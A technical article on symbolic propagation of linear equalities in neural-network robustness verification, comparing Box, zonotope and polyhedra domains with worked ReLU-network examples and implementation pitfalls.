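# Symbolic propagation of linear equalities between neurons in neural-network verification

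## Why a verifier loses precision when it bounds neurons one at a time

Neural-network verification tries to prove statements about every output a trained network can produce over a region of inputs. Many verifiers compute an interval for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain every value the neuron can take. Symbolic propagation of linear equalities can tighten these intervals. When a neuron is an exact linear function of earlier quantities, the verifier records the function and reuses it in later layers, so it can account for the inputs that two neurons share. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gave the technique a general form for neural networks, but the idea is much older and comes from compilers and program analysis.

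### The verification problem

A network with m inputs and n outputs is a function f from Rᵐ to Rⁿ. The user supplies a set X of inputs and a set C of permitted outputs, and the verifier has to prove f(X) ⊆ C, meaning that f(x) lies in C for every x in X.

The standard example is local robustness. Suppose the network classifies an image x₀ correctly. X is the set of images in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most δ, and C is the set of outputs in which the correct class has the highest score. A margin is the output for the correct class minus the output for one other class, so the network is robust on X if every margin is positive for every image in X. This property matters because attackers can often find a tiny change to an image that flips the classification, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

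Running the network on every input in X is infeasible. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) describes an image of the digit 8 in which each of 84 bright pixels may independently become brighter. With 64-bit floating-point pixel values, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ such images.

These networks alternate affine layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). An affine layer computes Wx + b, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant for each neuron. A ReLU then replaces each result v with max(0, v). A convolutional layer is also affine, with a sparse weight matrix that has repeated weights, so it needs no separate theory. Some networks also use max pooling, which outputs the largest value in a small group of neurons.

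### Enclosing a set with a shape

Since the verifier cannot enumerate X, it encloses X in a simple shape and pushes the shape through the network one operation at a time. This is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s to prove properties of programs. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can represent, such as boxes. An abstract transformer is the rule that carries a shape through one operation.

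The transformer must be sound, which means it may add points but must not lose any. If γ(a) is the set of points inside the shape a, and f# is the transformer of f, soundness requires f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every shape a. A composition of sound transformers is also sound, so if the last shape lies inside C, the property holds for every input in X. If the last shape extends outside C, the result is inconclusive, because the points outside C may be real outputs or points that the enclosure added.

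ReLU needs two more operations, because it behaves differently on either side of zero. The meet of a shape with a condition encloses the part of the shape where the condition holds. The join of two shapes encloses both. To carry a shape through a ReLU, the verifier takes its meet with v ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and its meet with v < 0, where it sets v to zero. It then joins the two results. An interval [−1, 3] splits into [0, 3] and the single value 0, and their join is [0, 3]. This loses no precision in one dimension. In two dimensions, a join can add many points that were in neither shape. For example, the smallest box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the whole unit square.

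Three domains matter here.

Box, also called the interval domain, keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron. It cannot express any relation between neurons.

A zonotope represents each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over an interval such as [−1, 1]. Neurons that share a noise symbol vary together, so the domain can express some relations between them, but it can only describe shapes that are symmetric about a centre.

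The polyhedra domain allows any set of linear inequalities between neurons and can therefore describe any closed convex shape with flat sides.

Gehr and colleagues compare the three on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), to which they apply an affine map whose first output is y = 2·x₁ − x₂. On the four points themselves, y ranges from −1 to 2. The property to prove is y ≥ −2.

| Domain | What it records | Integer points enclosed | Resulting range of y | Storage |
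|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a ≤ xᵢ ≤ b for each neuron | 9 | [−3, 3] | two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotope | each neuron as a sum over shared noise symbols | 7 | [−2, 2] | one coefficient per neuron and noise symbol |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequalities | 5 | [−1, 2] | exponential in the worst case |

The property is true, but the proof fails with Box. The zonotope is just tight enough for the proof to succeed because it excludes two corners of the box, (0, 3) and (2, 1), and y would equal −3 at (0, 3).

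On this evidence, the only reason not to use polyhedra is the time and memory they require. The usual algorithms store a polyhedron as both a list of inequalities and a list of corners. Miné (2012) points out in *Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* that a cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners. A robustness region around an image is such a cube, so for a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 dimensions, it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The joins that ReLUs require also take exponential time and space in the worst case, and Li and colleagues call the polyhedra domain impractical for large networks.

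Results for zonotopes are more mixed, because much of the time and memory they need depends on the implementation. The general-purpose zonotope libraries that Li and colleagues tried ran out of memory on a network of 89,572 hidden neurons, using a machine with 16 GB. But Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, had designed zonotope transformers specifically for neural networks, and Singh and colleagues report an average running time of 133 seconds on a network with 88,500 hidden units.

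Zonotopes have a second limitation that no implementation removes. They pass through affine layers without loss, but in general they cannot represent the result of a ReLU exactly. In an example from Li and colleagues, a neuron ranges over [−1, 3] before its ReLU. The transformer then gives it the interval [0, 3] with a new noise symbol, and the neuron's relation to its neighbour is lost.

### Two inputs and three neurons

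Li and colleagues show the loss in Box on an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], and three neurons follow, with no ReLU yet:

- y₁ = x₁ + x₂
- y₂ = x₁ − x₂
- z = y₁ + y₂

Box bounds the neurons in order. The value of y₁ is at least 0 + 0 and at most 1 + 1, so y₁ lies in [0, 2]. The value of y₂ is at least 0 − 1 and at most 1 − 0, so y₂ lies in [−1, 1]. Box then adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds, which puts z in [−1, 3].

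Substitution gives something else. Replace y₁ and y₂ by their definitions:

z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2·x₁

Hence z lies in [0, 2], and both ends occur. Box has returned an interval twice as wide as the truth.

The extra width comes from combinations of y₁ and y₂ that no input can produce. For z to equal 3, the same input would have to give y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1. But y₁ is 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y₂ is 0, and y₂ is 1 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y₁ is 1. These conditions require different values of x₂, but the intervals for y₁ and y₂ don't record that both neurons depend on x₂. Geometrically, the pairs (y₁, y₂) that the network can reach fill a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1) and area 2. The box formed by the two intervals has area 4, and the false extremes of z occur at corners of the box, outside the square.

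Suppose the margin in a robustness proof is z + 0.5. Its true range is [0.5, 2.5], so the network is robust. Box gives [−0.5, 3.5], which includes negative values, so it cannot prove robustness.

The slack also compounds with depth. If y₁ and y₂ feed into a second layer of the same form, with one neuron for the sum and one for the difference, the true outputs are 2·x₁ and 2·x₂. Each has width 2, but Box gives each a width of 4. Each further pair of such layers doubles the true width and quadruples the Box width, so after ten layers the true width is 32 and the Box width is 1,024. Real networks have less regular weights, but they also mix the same inputs repeatedly, which is enough to cause the effect.

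Each step computes the tightest interval it can. The tightest intervals for y₁ and y₂ are [0, 2] and [−1, 1], and given only those two intervals, the tightest for z is [−1, 3]. The final bound is still loose because the intervals for y₁ and y₂ allow pairs (y₁, y₂) that no input produces, and the bound on z must cover those pairs too. Miné (2007), in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, states the general fact that composing best abstractions does not usually give a best abstraction. He adds that, in practice, rewriting a program without changing what it computes can drastically change what an analyser can prove about it. For the network above, "add y₁ and y₂" and "double x₁" are the same function, but Box gives them different bounds.

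The verifier can avoid this loss by rewriting z in terms of x₁ and x₂ before it computes any interval. Box is then precise enough, because interval bounds over a box of inputs are exact for an affine expression in which each input appears once, since each input can take its worst value independently. A zonotope gives the same bounds. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5·ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5·ε₂, the ε₂ terms cancel in the sum, leaving z = 1 + ε₁, which again has the range [0, 2].

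### From compilers to neural networks

Researchers analysing ordinary programs encountered this problem long before anyone verified a neural network. Miné gives the example of a rate limiter, a loop that reads a signal between −128 and 128 and changes its output by at most 16 per step. The output always stays between −128 and 128, but an interval analysis gives an upper bound of 128 + 16n after n passes, because intervals cannot represent the relation between the new output, the old output and the signal.

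*Affine Relationships Among Variables of a Program* (Karr, 1976) presents a method for finding such relations automatically, for use in optimising compilers. A compiler that splits a loop across parallel processors has to know how the loop's variables depend on one another, and in practice the dependence is nearly always linear plus a constant. Karr's method gives each point in a program a system of linear equations, stored as a matrix, that holds whenever execution passes that point. An assignment changes the equations by substitution. A test such as I = 0 adds that equation on the branch where the test is true.

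The hard case is a merge, where two paths through the program come together. The set of points that satisfy one system or the other is generally not the solution set of any linear system, so Karr takes the smallest affine space (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue) that contains both. This can reveal equations that appear on neither path. In one of his examples, a loop raises I by 1 and J by 3 on each pass and leaves K unchanged. On entry, I = 2 and J − K = 5; after one pass, I = 3 and J − K = 8. The merge replaces these two pairs of equations with one that both imply, J = K + 3·I − 1, which then holds on every later pass. For n variables, the domain needs memory of order n² and time of order n³, far less than polyhedra need. But it cannot express inequalities such as J ≤ 100, so a verifier that needs bounds must get them somewhere else.

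Affine arithmetic, which dates from 1994, refines interval arithmetic by writing each computed quantity as a linear expression in synthetic variables, so that correlated errors can cancel. The noise symbols of a zonotope play the same role as these variables.

Miné took a lighter approach than either, leaving the abstract domain as it was and changing the expressions that the analyser passes to it. Before the domain processes an assignment V := e, the analyser replaces e with a simpler expression e′. The replacement is sound if, for all variable values that the current shape allows, e′ can take every value that e can. It does not have to be valid outside the shape, so the analyser can use the bounds it has already found.

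The first half of the method, linearization, turns an arbitrary expression into a constant plus a weighted sum of variables, combining like terms. The constant and the weights may be intervals. For Y := 3·X − X with X in [0, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 3] − [0, 1] = [−1, 3], while linearization first reduces the expression to 2·X and obtains [0, 2]. The plain result is wider because X occurs twice and interval subtraction treats the occurrences as unrelated. The two-input network gave the same two intervals for the same reason.

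A product of two variables has no linear form, so the analyser replaces one of the factors by its interval. The choice of factor can affect how tight the resulting bound is. Let T = X·Y − X·Z + Z, with X in [0, 1], Y in [0, 0.1] and Z in [0, 0.2]. The true range of T is [0, 0.2], and plain intervals give [−0.2, 0.3]. Replacing X by its interval in both products leaves [0, 1]·Y + [0, 1]·Z, which lies in [0, 0.3]. Replacing Y and Z instead gives [−0.2, 0.3], the same as plain intervals. No choice is best in all cases, and Miné offers several strategies.

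Linearization works within a single expression, so it doesn't help when a program computes y₁, then y₂, and then z = y₁ + y₂. The last expression has no repeated variable to combine. The second half of the method, symbolic constant propagation, handles this case. The analyser keeps a table that maps each variable to the expression last assigned to it, and substitutes from the table before it linearizes. With y₁ ↦ x₁ + x₂ and y₂ ↦ x₁ − x₂ in the table, z becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), which linearization reduces to 2·x₁. When a program overwrites a variable, the analyser must also remove the old variable from every entry that contains it. Where two paths merge, it keeps an entry only if both tables hold exactly the same expression, which is much less precise than Karr's merge but takes much less computation.

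When an analyser has only a range for a variable, it should leave the variable as a symbol and substitute the range at the end, a rule that carries over directly to neural networks. Suppose the table holds X ↦ [0, 1] and Y ↦ X, and the program computes Z := X − 0.5·Y. Replacing both variables with ranges immediately gives [0, 1] − 0.5·[0, 1], or [−0.5, 1]. Replacing Y with X and keeping X as a symbol gives 0.5·X, or [0, 0.5].

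Miné tested both techniques together in Astrée, a static analyser that checks flight-control software for run-time errors and raises an alarm for each operation it cannot prove safe. Alarms fell from 391 to 0 on a program of 70,000 lines and from 282 to 0 on one of 400,000 lines, with almost no extra memory. On a program of 9,500 lines, the count stayed at 8 and the analysis took 160 seconds instead of 90. The analysis was faster on the larger programs because tighter bounds let it reach a stable result for their loops in fewer iterations. A feedforward network has no loops, so only the gain in precision could carry over.

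Gehr and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to neural networks with AI2, which treats a network as a program made of affine maps guarded by linear conditions. AI2 can analyze this program using Box, zonotopes or polyhedra. It proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, and proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with Box. AI2 can gain more precision by tracking several zonotopes at once, which delays some of the joins, but the computation required grows with the number of zonotopes.

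In the same year, Wang, Pei and colleagues published ReluVal, a verifier designed specifically to propagate symbolic intervals, which are bounds written as expressions in the inputs. Li and colleagues separated the symbolic part from the intervals so that it can work with any numeric domain, much as Miné's table does for programs.

Li and colleagues justify symbolic substitution by how networks behave over small input regions. Substitution handles affine layers exactly, and these account for most of the arithmetic in a network, but the ReLUs between them are an obstacle. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative anywhere in the region X, the ReLU is the identity on X. If they show that its input is never positive, the ReLU is the constant zero. In both cases the output is still an exact linear expression, so substitution can continue into the next layer. Li and colleagues call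 such neurons definitely activated or definitely deactivated, and both kinds are commonly called stable. They found that a significant proportion of the ReLUs in their test networks were stable for small perturbations. For each unstable ReLU, their method introduces a new symbol known only by its bounds.

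## Recording linear equalities through affine layers and stable ReLUs

Li and colleagues' procedure passes through the network once, from inputs to outputs, and updates an abstract state after each operation. It has one rule each for assignments, conditions and joins. A ReLU doesn't need its own rule because the verifier can build it from these operations.

### What the state contains

The state has four parts:

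- n#, an element of the underlying numeric domain. With Box, this is one interval per variable.
- C, the set of free symbols. These are variables with bounds but no equation.
- S, the set of constrained variables. Each of these equals a linear expression.
- ξ, the symbolic map, which gives the expression for each variable in S.

The expressions in ξ may contain only free symbols. In Miné's table for programs, an expression may contain any variable as long as the definitions don't form a cycle, so the analyser needs a strategy for choosing substitutions. Li and colleagues' restriction makes such a strategy unnecessary, because a single round of substitution always leaves only free symbols.

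Together, the four parts describe every combination of values that lies inside n# and satisfies all the equations in ξ. At the start, the inputs are the free symbols, n# holds their bounds, and S and ξ are empty.

### How the rules update the state

For an affine assignment v := w₁·u₁ + … + wₖ·uₖ + b, the verifier replaces each constrained uᵢ with its expression ξ(uᵢ) and collects like terms, leaving an expression e in which each free symbol appears once. The verifier stores v ↦ e, adds v to S and removes it from C. It then passes the assignment v := e to the numeric domain. This last step improves precision because Box computes an interval for e instead of for the original right-hand side.

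The substitution is sound because every point the state describes satisfies uᵢ = ξ(uᵢ), so e and the original expression have the same value at each such point.

If the right-hand side is a constant b, the verifier deletes any entry for v and makes v a free symbol, and the numeric domain gives v the interval [b, b].

A condition such as v ≥ 0 changes only n#, through the numeric domain's meet. The equations in ξ held at every point before the test, so they also hold at the points that pass it. Leaving ξ unchanged can lose information, since a test v = 0 would justify a new equation, which Karr's method would add. Miné also leaves his table unchanged at tests, and calls this "sound but coarse".

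At a join, the numeric domain joins its two elements, and ξ keeps only the entries that both maps share, as in Miné's table. A variable that loses its entry becomes a free symbol, and from then on the verifier has only the variable's bounds in n#.

### What the rules do at a ReLU

To process a := ReLU(w₁·u₁ + … + wₖ·uₖ + b), the verifier assigns the affine expression to a, which stores the entry a ↦ e. It then splits the state by the sign of a, assigns 0 to a where a < 0, and joins the two sides. Both sides come from the same state, so their maps agree on every earlier neuron, and the join can remove only the entry for a.

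If the bounds on e show that a is never negative, the side with a < 0 is empty. The result is then just the side with a ≥ 0, whose map still contains a ↦ e, so an active ReLU keeps its expression.

If the bounds show that a is always negative, only the side with a := 0 remains. The rule for constants turns a into a free symbol with the interval [0, 0], which adds nothing to any later sum. Li and colleagues describe this as recording the value 0 for the neuron. An implementation can store 0 directly in the map to avoid carrying a symbol that never varies.

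When both sides contain points, the ReLU is unstable, and a becomes a free symbol.

These derivations assume that a join with an empty side returns the other side unchanged, but Li and colleagues' pseudocode for the join omits this case. A program that followed it literally would compare a ↦ e with the empty side's map, which has no entry for a, and would drop the equation of every active neuron. The program must either check for an empty side before joining, or check the interval of a first and skip the split.

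The 2019 rules split on a > 0 and a < 0, which leaves out a = 0. *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal version of the method, corrects this by splitting on a ≥ 0 and a < 0. However, closed intervals cannot express a < 0, so a program that uses them may test a ≤ 0 instead. For a neuron with range [0, 3], the negative case then contains the single value 0, and the join removes the neuron's equation even though the ReLU is the identity on the whole range. A program can avoid this by treating a neuron as active whenever its lower bound is at least 0.

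Newer verifiers handle stable ReLUs in the same way. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, give active ReLUs a slope of 1 and inactive ones a slope of 0, and approximate only the unstable ones. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats ReLUs the same way, with exact composition through affine and convolutional layers. These verifiers keep a lower and an upper linear bound for each neuron, whereas Li and colleagues keep one equation. But if everything before a neuron is affine or a stable ReLU, the two bounds are the same expression and give the same equality as Li and colleagues' method.

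### The example network

Li and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = 2x + 3y
- h₂ = x − y
- o = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)

Let x range over [4, 6] and y over [3, 4], and let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. The verifier then obtains the following.

| Operation | Entry in the symbolic map | Interval with the map | Interval with Box alone |
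|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ := 2x + 3y | 2x + 3y | [17, 24] | [17, 24] |
| a₁ := ReLU(h₁) | 2x + 3y | [17, 24] | [17, 24] |
| h₂ := x − y | x − y | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| a₂ := ReLU(h₂) | x − y | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| o := a₁ − a₂ | x + 4y | [16, 22] | [14, 24] |

Neither h₁ nor h₂ can be negative, so both ReLUs are active and leave their expressions unchanged. Substituting these into the output gives (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y. The minimum is 16, at x = 4, y = 3, and the maximum is 22, at x = 6, y = 4, so the output's true range is [16, 22].

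Box gives the output a lower bound of 17 − 3 = 14. No input reaches it, because a₁ = 17 only at (4, 3) and a₂ = 3 only at (6, 3). The upper bound of 24 is also unreachable, because a₁ = 24 only at (6, 4) and a₂ = 0 only at (4, 4). The recorded equation proves that the output never falls below 15, which Box's lower bound is too loose to show.

The two methods give the same results for h₁ and h₂ and differ only at the output. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports the same pattern in another small network, where the bounds are exact for the earliest neurons but lose precision from the next layer on, because that layer's inputs may depend on one another.

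An inactive ReLU can remove the difference between the methods. If h₂ has a bias of −4, it ranges over [−4, −1], so a₂ is 0 and the output is 2x + 3y. Box then gives the exact range, [17, 24], because only one path from the inputs to the output remains.

### Reading off the bounds

To turn an expression into an interval, the verifier uses the signs of its coefficients. Let e = c₀ + c₁·s₁ + … + cₖ·sₖ, where each free symbol sᵢ ranges over [lᵢ, uᵢ]. Then

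min e = c₀ + Σ(cᵢ > 0) cᵢ·lᵢ + Σ(cᵢ < 0) cᵢ·uᵢ

max e = c₀ + Σ(cᵢ > 0) cᵢ·uᵢ + Σ(cᵢ < 0) cᵢ·lᵢ

The expression e reaches its minimum at a corner of the box where each symbol with a positive coefficient takes its lower bound and each symbol with a negative coefficient takes its upper bound. Because e is continuous, it also takes every value between its minimum and maximum.

Code often uses an equivalent form with the midpoint mᵢ and half-width rᵢ of each interval. The range of e is (c₀ + Σ cᵢ·mᵢ) ± Σ |cᵢ|·rᵢ. For x + 4y, the midpoints are 5 and 3.5 and the half-widths are 1 and 0.5, so the range is 19 ± 3.

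A program that ignores the signs and pairs lower bounds with lower bounds gets [4 − 3, 6 − 4] = [1, 2] for h₂, whose true range is [0, 3]. This error is worse than a loose bound because the interval leaves out values the neuron can take.

### Why the method is exact when every ReLU is stable

SymBox here means symbolic propagation on top of Box. If the input region X is a box and every ReLU in the network is stable on X, then in exact arithmetic SymBox computes the true range of every neuron.

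The proof goes through the neurons in the order the verifier reaches them. It shows that each neuron's expression is an affine function of the inputs alone and equals the neuron's value at every point of X. This is immediate for the inputs.

At an affine operation, the verifier replaces each operand with an expression already shown to equal it on X. The result is again an affine function of the inputs. After the verifier collects terms, each input appears once, and the sign rule gives its exact minimum and maximum over the box.

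At a ReLU, the interval for its input is therefore the true range. Since the ReLU is stable, this range lies entirely on one side of zero, and the verifier can detect that. It keeps the expression if the ReLU is active and stores 0 if it is inactive. Both equal the ReLU's output everywhere on X, and neither brings in a new symbol. The argument then continues to the next layer. ∎

The only assumption is that the ReLUs are stable. Part of what follows is that SymBox can prove this. Box alone can fail to do so. For example, if we change y₂ to x₁ − x₂ + 1 and z to y₁ + y₂ − 1 in the three-neuron network from the previous section, and put a ReLU after each neuron, all three ReLUs are active and z is still 2·x₁, with range [0, 2]. But Box gives [−1, 3] for z, so it cannot classify z's ReLU as stable.

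This also limits a shortcut in Luna. When all the layers before a neuron are affine, LeCates and Wu keep the plain interval bounds and skip the tighter symbolic computation, because they consider interval bounds exact in that case. Interval bounds are exact after one affine layer but can be loose after two in a row, as the unmodified three-neuron network shows. The shortcut remains sound, but a ReLU placed after z would count as unstable even though it is stable.

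Each neuron's interval is exact, but an interval computed by combining these intervals may not be, so a robustness proof should treat the margin between two outputs as one more neuron. Suppose the example network has a rival output o′ = a₁ − 2·a₂ − 1, which equals 5y − 1. Its range, [14, 19], overlaps the range of o, [16, 22]. Subtracting the intervals puts the margin in [−3, 8], so the proof fails. Subtracting the expressions gives o − o′ = x − y + 1, with range [1, 4], so the margin is always positive. In Luna, LeCates and Wu do this by appending the property to the network as a final affine layer.

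The theorem also requires the input region to be a box. Yang and colleagues point out that this holds for the two image regions mentioned earlier, a fixed limit on the change to each pixel and the brightening of bright pixels. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes does not give a box, and in n dimensions the smallest box around such a region has n! times its volume. The recorded equations remain exact on the original region, but the sign rule then gives the range over the enclosing box.

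Few networks have only stable ReLUs, even for small perturbations. In the preprint of their paper, Li and colleagues report that, for one image on a network with 60 hidden neurons, SymBox proved 59 of them stable at the smallest tolerance they list. The theorem then doesn't cover the whole network, but the proof still applies to every neuron that has only stable ReLUs before it.

### Other affine layers

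The assignment rule applies to any affine expression, so it covers average pooling as well as fully connected and convolutional layers. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, 1/4 each for a 2 × 2 window.

Box can lose precision at average pooling because neighbouring neurons often depend on the same pixels. In the three-neuron network, the average of y₁ and y₂ is x₁, which ranges over [0, 1], but Box gives [−0.5, 1.5].

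Batch normalisation rescales each value using a mean and a variance. During training, these come from the current batch of examples, so the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. After training, the network uses stored averages μ and σ², and the layer computes

v ↦ γ·(v − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant. As Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, observe, this is only a scaling and a shift. The verifier can fold it into the preceding affine layer before the analysis starts. Box loses nothing here, because each output depends on a single value.

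A residual block adds its own input u to the result of a few layers, so that the output is F(u) + u. Boopathy and colleagues handle the addition by adding an identity matrix to the composed weights of the block. When all the ReLUs in the block are stable, this gives an exact equation. For a block with two affine layers around one layer of ReLUs, the output is

(W₂·D·W₁ + I)·u + W₂·D·b₁ + b₂

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active ReLU and 0 for each inactive one.

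The benefit of recording this equation depends on whether the block's output rises or falls as its input rises. Let u be the neuron h₂ from the example, with range [0, 3], and let the block compute −0.5·ReLU(u). The sum of u and the block's output is 0.5·u, with range [0, 1.5]. Box treats the two terms as unrelated, so it adds [−1.5, 0] to [0, 3] and gets [−1.5, 3], which is three times as wide.

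More generally, suppose a one-neuron block multiplies its input by w and the input has width d. The true width of the sum is |1 + w|·d, and Box gives (1 + |w|)·d. The two widths are equal when w ≥ 0. At w = −1, the sum is constant, but Box gives it a width of 2d.

A verifier that works forwards can treat the residual addition as an ordinary assignment with two operands. One that substitutes backwards from the output reaches u along two paths, so it must add the coefficients from both before it substitutes for u. It must also count each constant only once, because counting it twice would shift the bounds. LeCates and Wu have Luna process each node only after everything that depends on it, and they send the constant down only one path.

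### Mistakes in implementation

The most likely mistake is to store an expression that still contains constrained variables. In the example, a program might record o ↦ a₁ − a₂ and evaluate it with the intervals for a₁ and a₂, which gives [14, 24], the same as Box. This result is sound, so tests for soundness won't reveal the mistake. The usual sign is that SymBox and Box give the same interval for every neuron after the first layer. To catch the mistake directly, the program can check that every symbol in a stored expression belongs to C.

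Two of the faults described earlier also produce [14, 24] here, and the map helps tell them apart. If the join mishandles empty sides, the entry for o is again a₁ − a₂, but a₁ and a₂ are now free symbols, so the check on C passes. If the program requires a lower bound strictly above zero, it treats h₂ as unstable, and the entry for o is 2x + 3y − a₂.

Reusing a name is more dangerous. Suppose the program has stored a₁ ↦ 2x + 3y and then saves memory by writing the value of a₂ into x. The entry for a₁ still contains x, but x now stands for the original x − y and ranges over [0, 3]. At the output, the program computes (2x + 3y) − x = x + 3y and reports [9, 15]. The true range is [16, 22], so the reported interval contains no value the network can produce, and the program would wrongly verify that the output never exceeds 15.

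Miné's method guards against this by removing the old x from every entry. Here there is no earlier definition of x to substitute, so the method discards the equation for a₁ and the result returns to [14, 24], which is sound but loose. The assignment rule of Li and colleagues has no such step, but a feedforward network doesn't need one if every value has its own name, including separate names for a neuron before and after its ReLU. The ReLU rule overwrites a with 0 on one side of its split, but a is a constrained variable at that point, so no other expression can contain it.

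The example network is a useful regression test for both kinds of error. The output at (4, 3) is 16, so the interval [9, 15] is unsound. Because both ReLUs are stable, the computed bounds must equal the outputs at (4, 3) and (6, 4), which are 16 and 22. If the computed interval is wider than [16, 22], the program has lost an equation.

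## Choosing what to keep at an unstable ReLU

The exactness theorem of the previous section holds only until the first unstable ReLU. Let h be the input of such a ReLU and r = max(0, h) its output. The verifier has proved that h lies in [l, u], where l < 0 < u. If h actually takes both signs, then r equals 0 for some inputs and h for others. No linear function of h equals r in both cases, so the verifier cannot record an equality for r and must keep weaker information instead.

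Li and colleagues illustrate this case by changing the range of y in the example network to [4.5, 5], while x still ranges over [4, 6]. The first hidden neuron, h₁ = 2x + 3y, lies in [21.5, 27], so its ReLU is active and a₁ = 2x + 3y. The second, h₂ = x − y, lies in [−1, 1.5], so its ReLU is unstable.

The network's output is o = 2x + 3y − max(0, x − y), which is the smaller of 2x + 3y and x + 4y. Both expressions increase with x and y, so the exact output range is [21.5, 26], with the minimum at (4, 4.5) and the maximum at (6, 5).

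### A free symbol or a pair of constants

The free symbol s that Li and colleagues use for an unstable ReLU has the interval [0, u]. In the example, s ranges over [0, 1.5] and the output's entry in the symbolic map is 2x + 3y − s. Its bounds are

- lower: 8 + 13.5 − 1.5 = 20
- upper: 12 + 15 − 0 = 27

Box subtracts [0, 1.5] from [21.5, 27] and also gets [20, 27]. The symbolic map does not tighten the bounds here, because the only other term in the output is 2x + 3y, and Box already computes the range of that term exactly.

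The free symbol is useful when later layers use the same neuron more than once. Suppose the next layer computes p₁ = a₁ + a₂ and p₂ = a₁ − a₂, and a later neuron adds p₁ and p₂. Both p₁ and p₂ are always positive, so applying ReLU does not change them. With the map, the sum is (2x + 3y + s) + (2x + 3y − s) = 4x + 6y, and its range [43, 54] is exact. Box gives [21.5, 28.5] for p₁ and [20, 27] for p₂, so its range for the sum is [41.5, 55.5].

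ReluVal uses constants instead of a symbol. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) store a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, both as linear expressions in the inputs. At an unstable ReLU, they replace the lower bound with 0. If the upper bound can be zero or negative anywhere in the region, they replace it with the constant u, because a negative value can't be an upper bound on a ReLU's output.

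This again gives [20, 27] for the output o. For the sum p₁ + p₂, it gives [41.5, 55.5], the same as Box. The bounds on p₁ contain the constants 0 and 1.5 in place of a₂, and the bounds on p₂ contain −1.5 and 0. Since a₂ no longer appears in either set of bounds, its contributions cannot cancel in the sum. ReluVal makes up for such losses by bisecting the input ranges and repeating the analysis on the pieces.

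ReluVal's rule has an advantage over the free symbol when the upper expression is positive over the whole region but the lower one is not, because it keeps the upper expression. For example, the second-layer neuron g = x − 4·a₂ has lower expression x − 6, with range [−2, 0], and upper expression x, with range [4, 6]. ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and keeps the upper one, which preserves the bound ReLU(g) ≤ x. Li and colleagues' method has a single expression, x − 4s, with range [−2, 6], and replaces the whole neuron with a new symbol in [0, 6]. If a later neuron computes ReLU(g) − x, ReluVal gives an upper bound of 0, while the free symbol gives 6 − 4 = 2.

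### Keeping a slope and bounding the remainder

A free symbol discards everything that r has in common with h. The verifier can keep part of it by choosing a slope t between 0 and 1 and writing

r = t·h + s, where s stands for r − t·h.

This equation holds by definition. The verifier now needs to bound the remainder s instead of r. When h is negative, s = −t·h, which is at most −t·l. When h is positive, s = (1 − t)·h, which is at most (1 − t)·u. So s ranges from 0 to the larger of −t·l and (1 − t)·u.

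Slope 0 gives back the free symbol, with s in [0, u]. As t grows, (1 − t)·u shrinks and −t·l grows. They meet at

λ = u / (u − l),

where both equal −λ·l. This slope makes the remainder's interval as narrow as possible.

It is also the slope that Singh and colleagues use in DeepZ, their zonotope verifier. They write the output of an unstable ReLU as

r = λ·h + μ + μ·ε, with μ = −λ·l/2,

where ε is a new noise symbol in [−1, 1]. The part μ + μ·ε ranges over [0, −λ·l], so it is the remainder s in zonotope form. Singh and colleagues arrive at λ by drawing r against h. Each slope encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides, and they prove that λ gives the parallelogram of least area. The two criteria agree because the area is the width of the remainder's interval times u − l.

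In the example, λ = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and μ = 0.3. Therefore

a₂ = 0.6·(x − y) + 0.3 + 0.3·ε

o = 2x + 3y − a₂ = 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.3 − 0.3·ε

- lower: 5.6 + 16.2 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 21.2
- upper: 8.4 + 18 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 26.4

The range [21.2, 26.4] has width 5.2, compared with 7 for the free symbol and 4.5 for the exact range. Half of the 1.8 reduction from the free symbol's width comes from the remainder, whose width falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and the other half comes from the inputs. The slope lowers the coefficient of x from 2 to 1.4 and raises that of y from 3 to 3.6. Since x varies by 2 and y by only 0.5, this reduces the width by 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

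This result is consistent with a theorem of Li and colleagues, which states that, for fully connected networks and box-shaped input regions, symbolic propagation on Box is more precise than zonotopes alone. Their proof assumes that the zonotope domain also assigns a constant interval with lower bound 0 at an unstable ReLU. The earlier zonotope transformers they built on, which correspond to slope 0, satisfy this assumption, but DeepZ does not. The theorem does not extend to DeepZ, because on the example network DeepZ's interval [21.2, 26.4] lies strictly inside the interval [20, 27] from symbolic propagation on Box.

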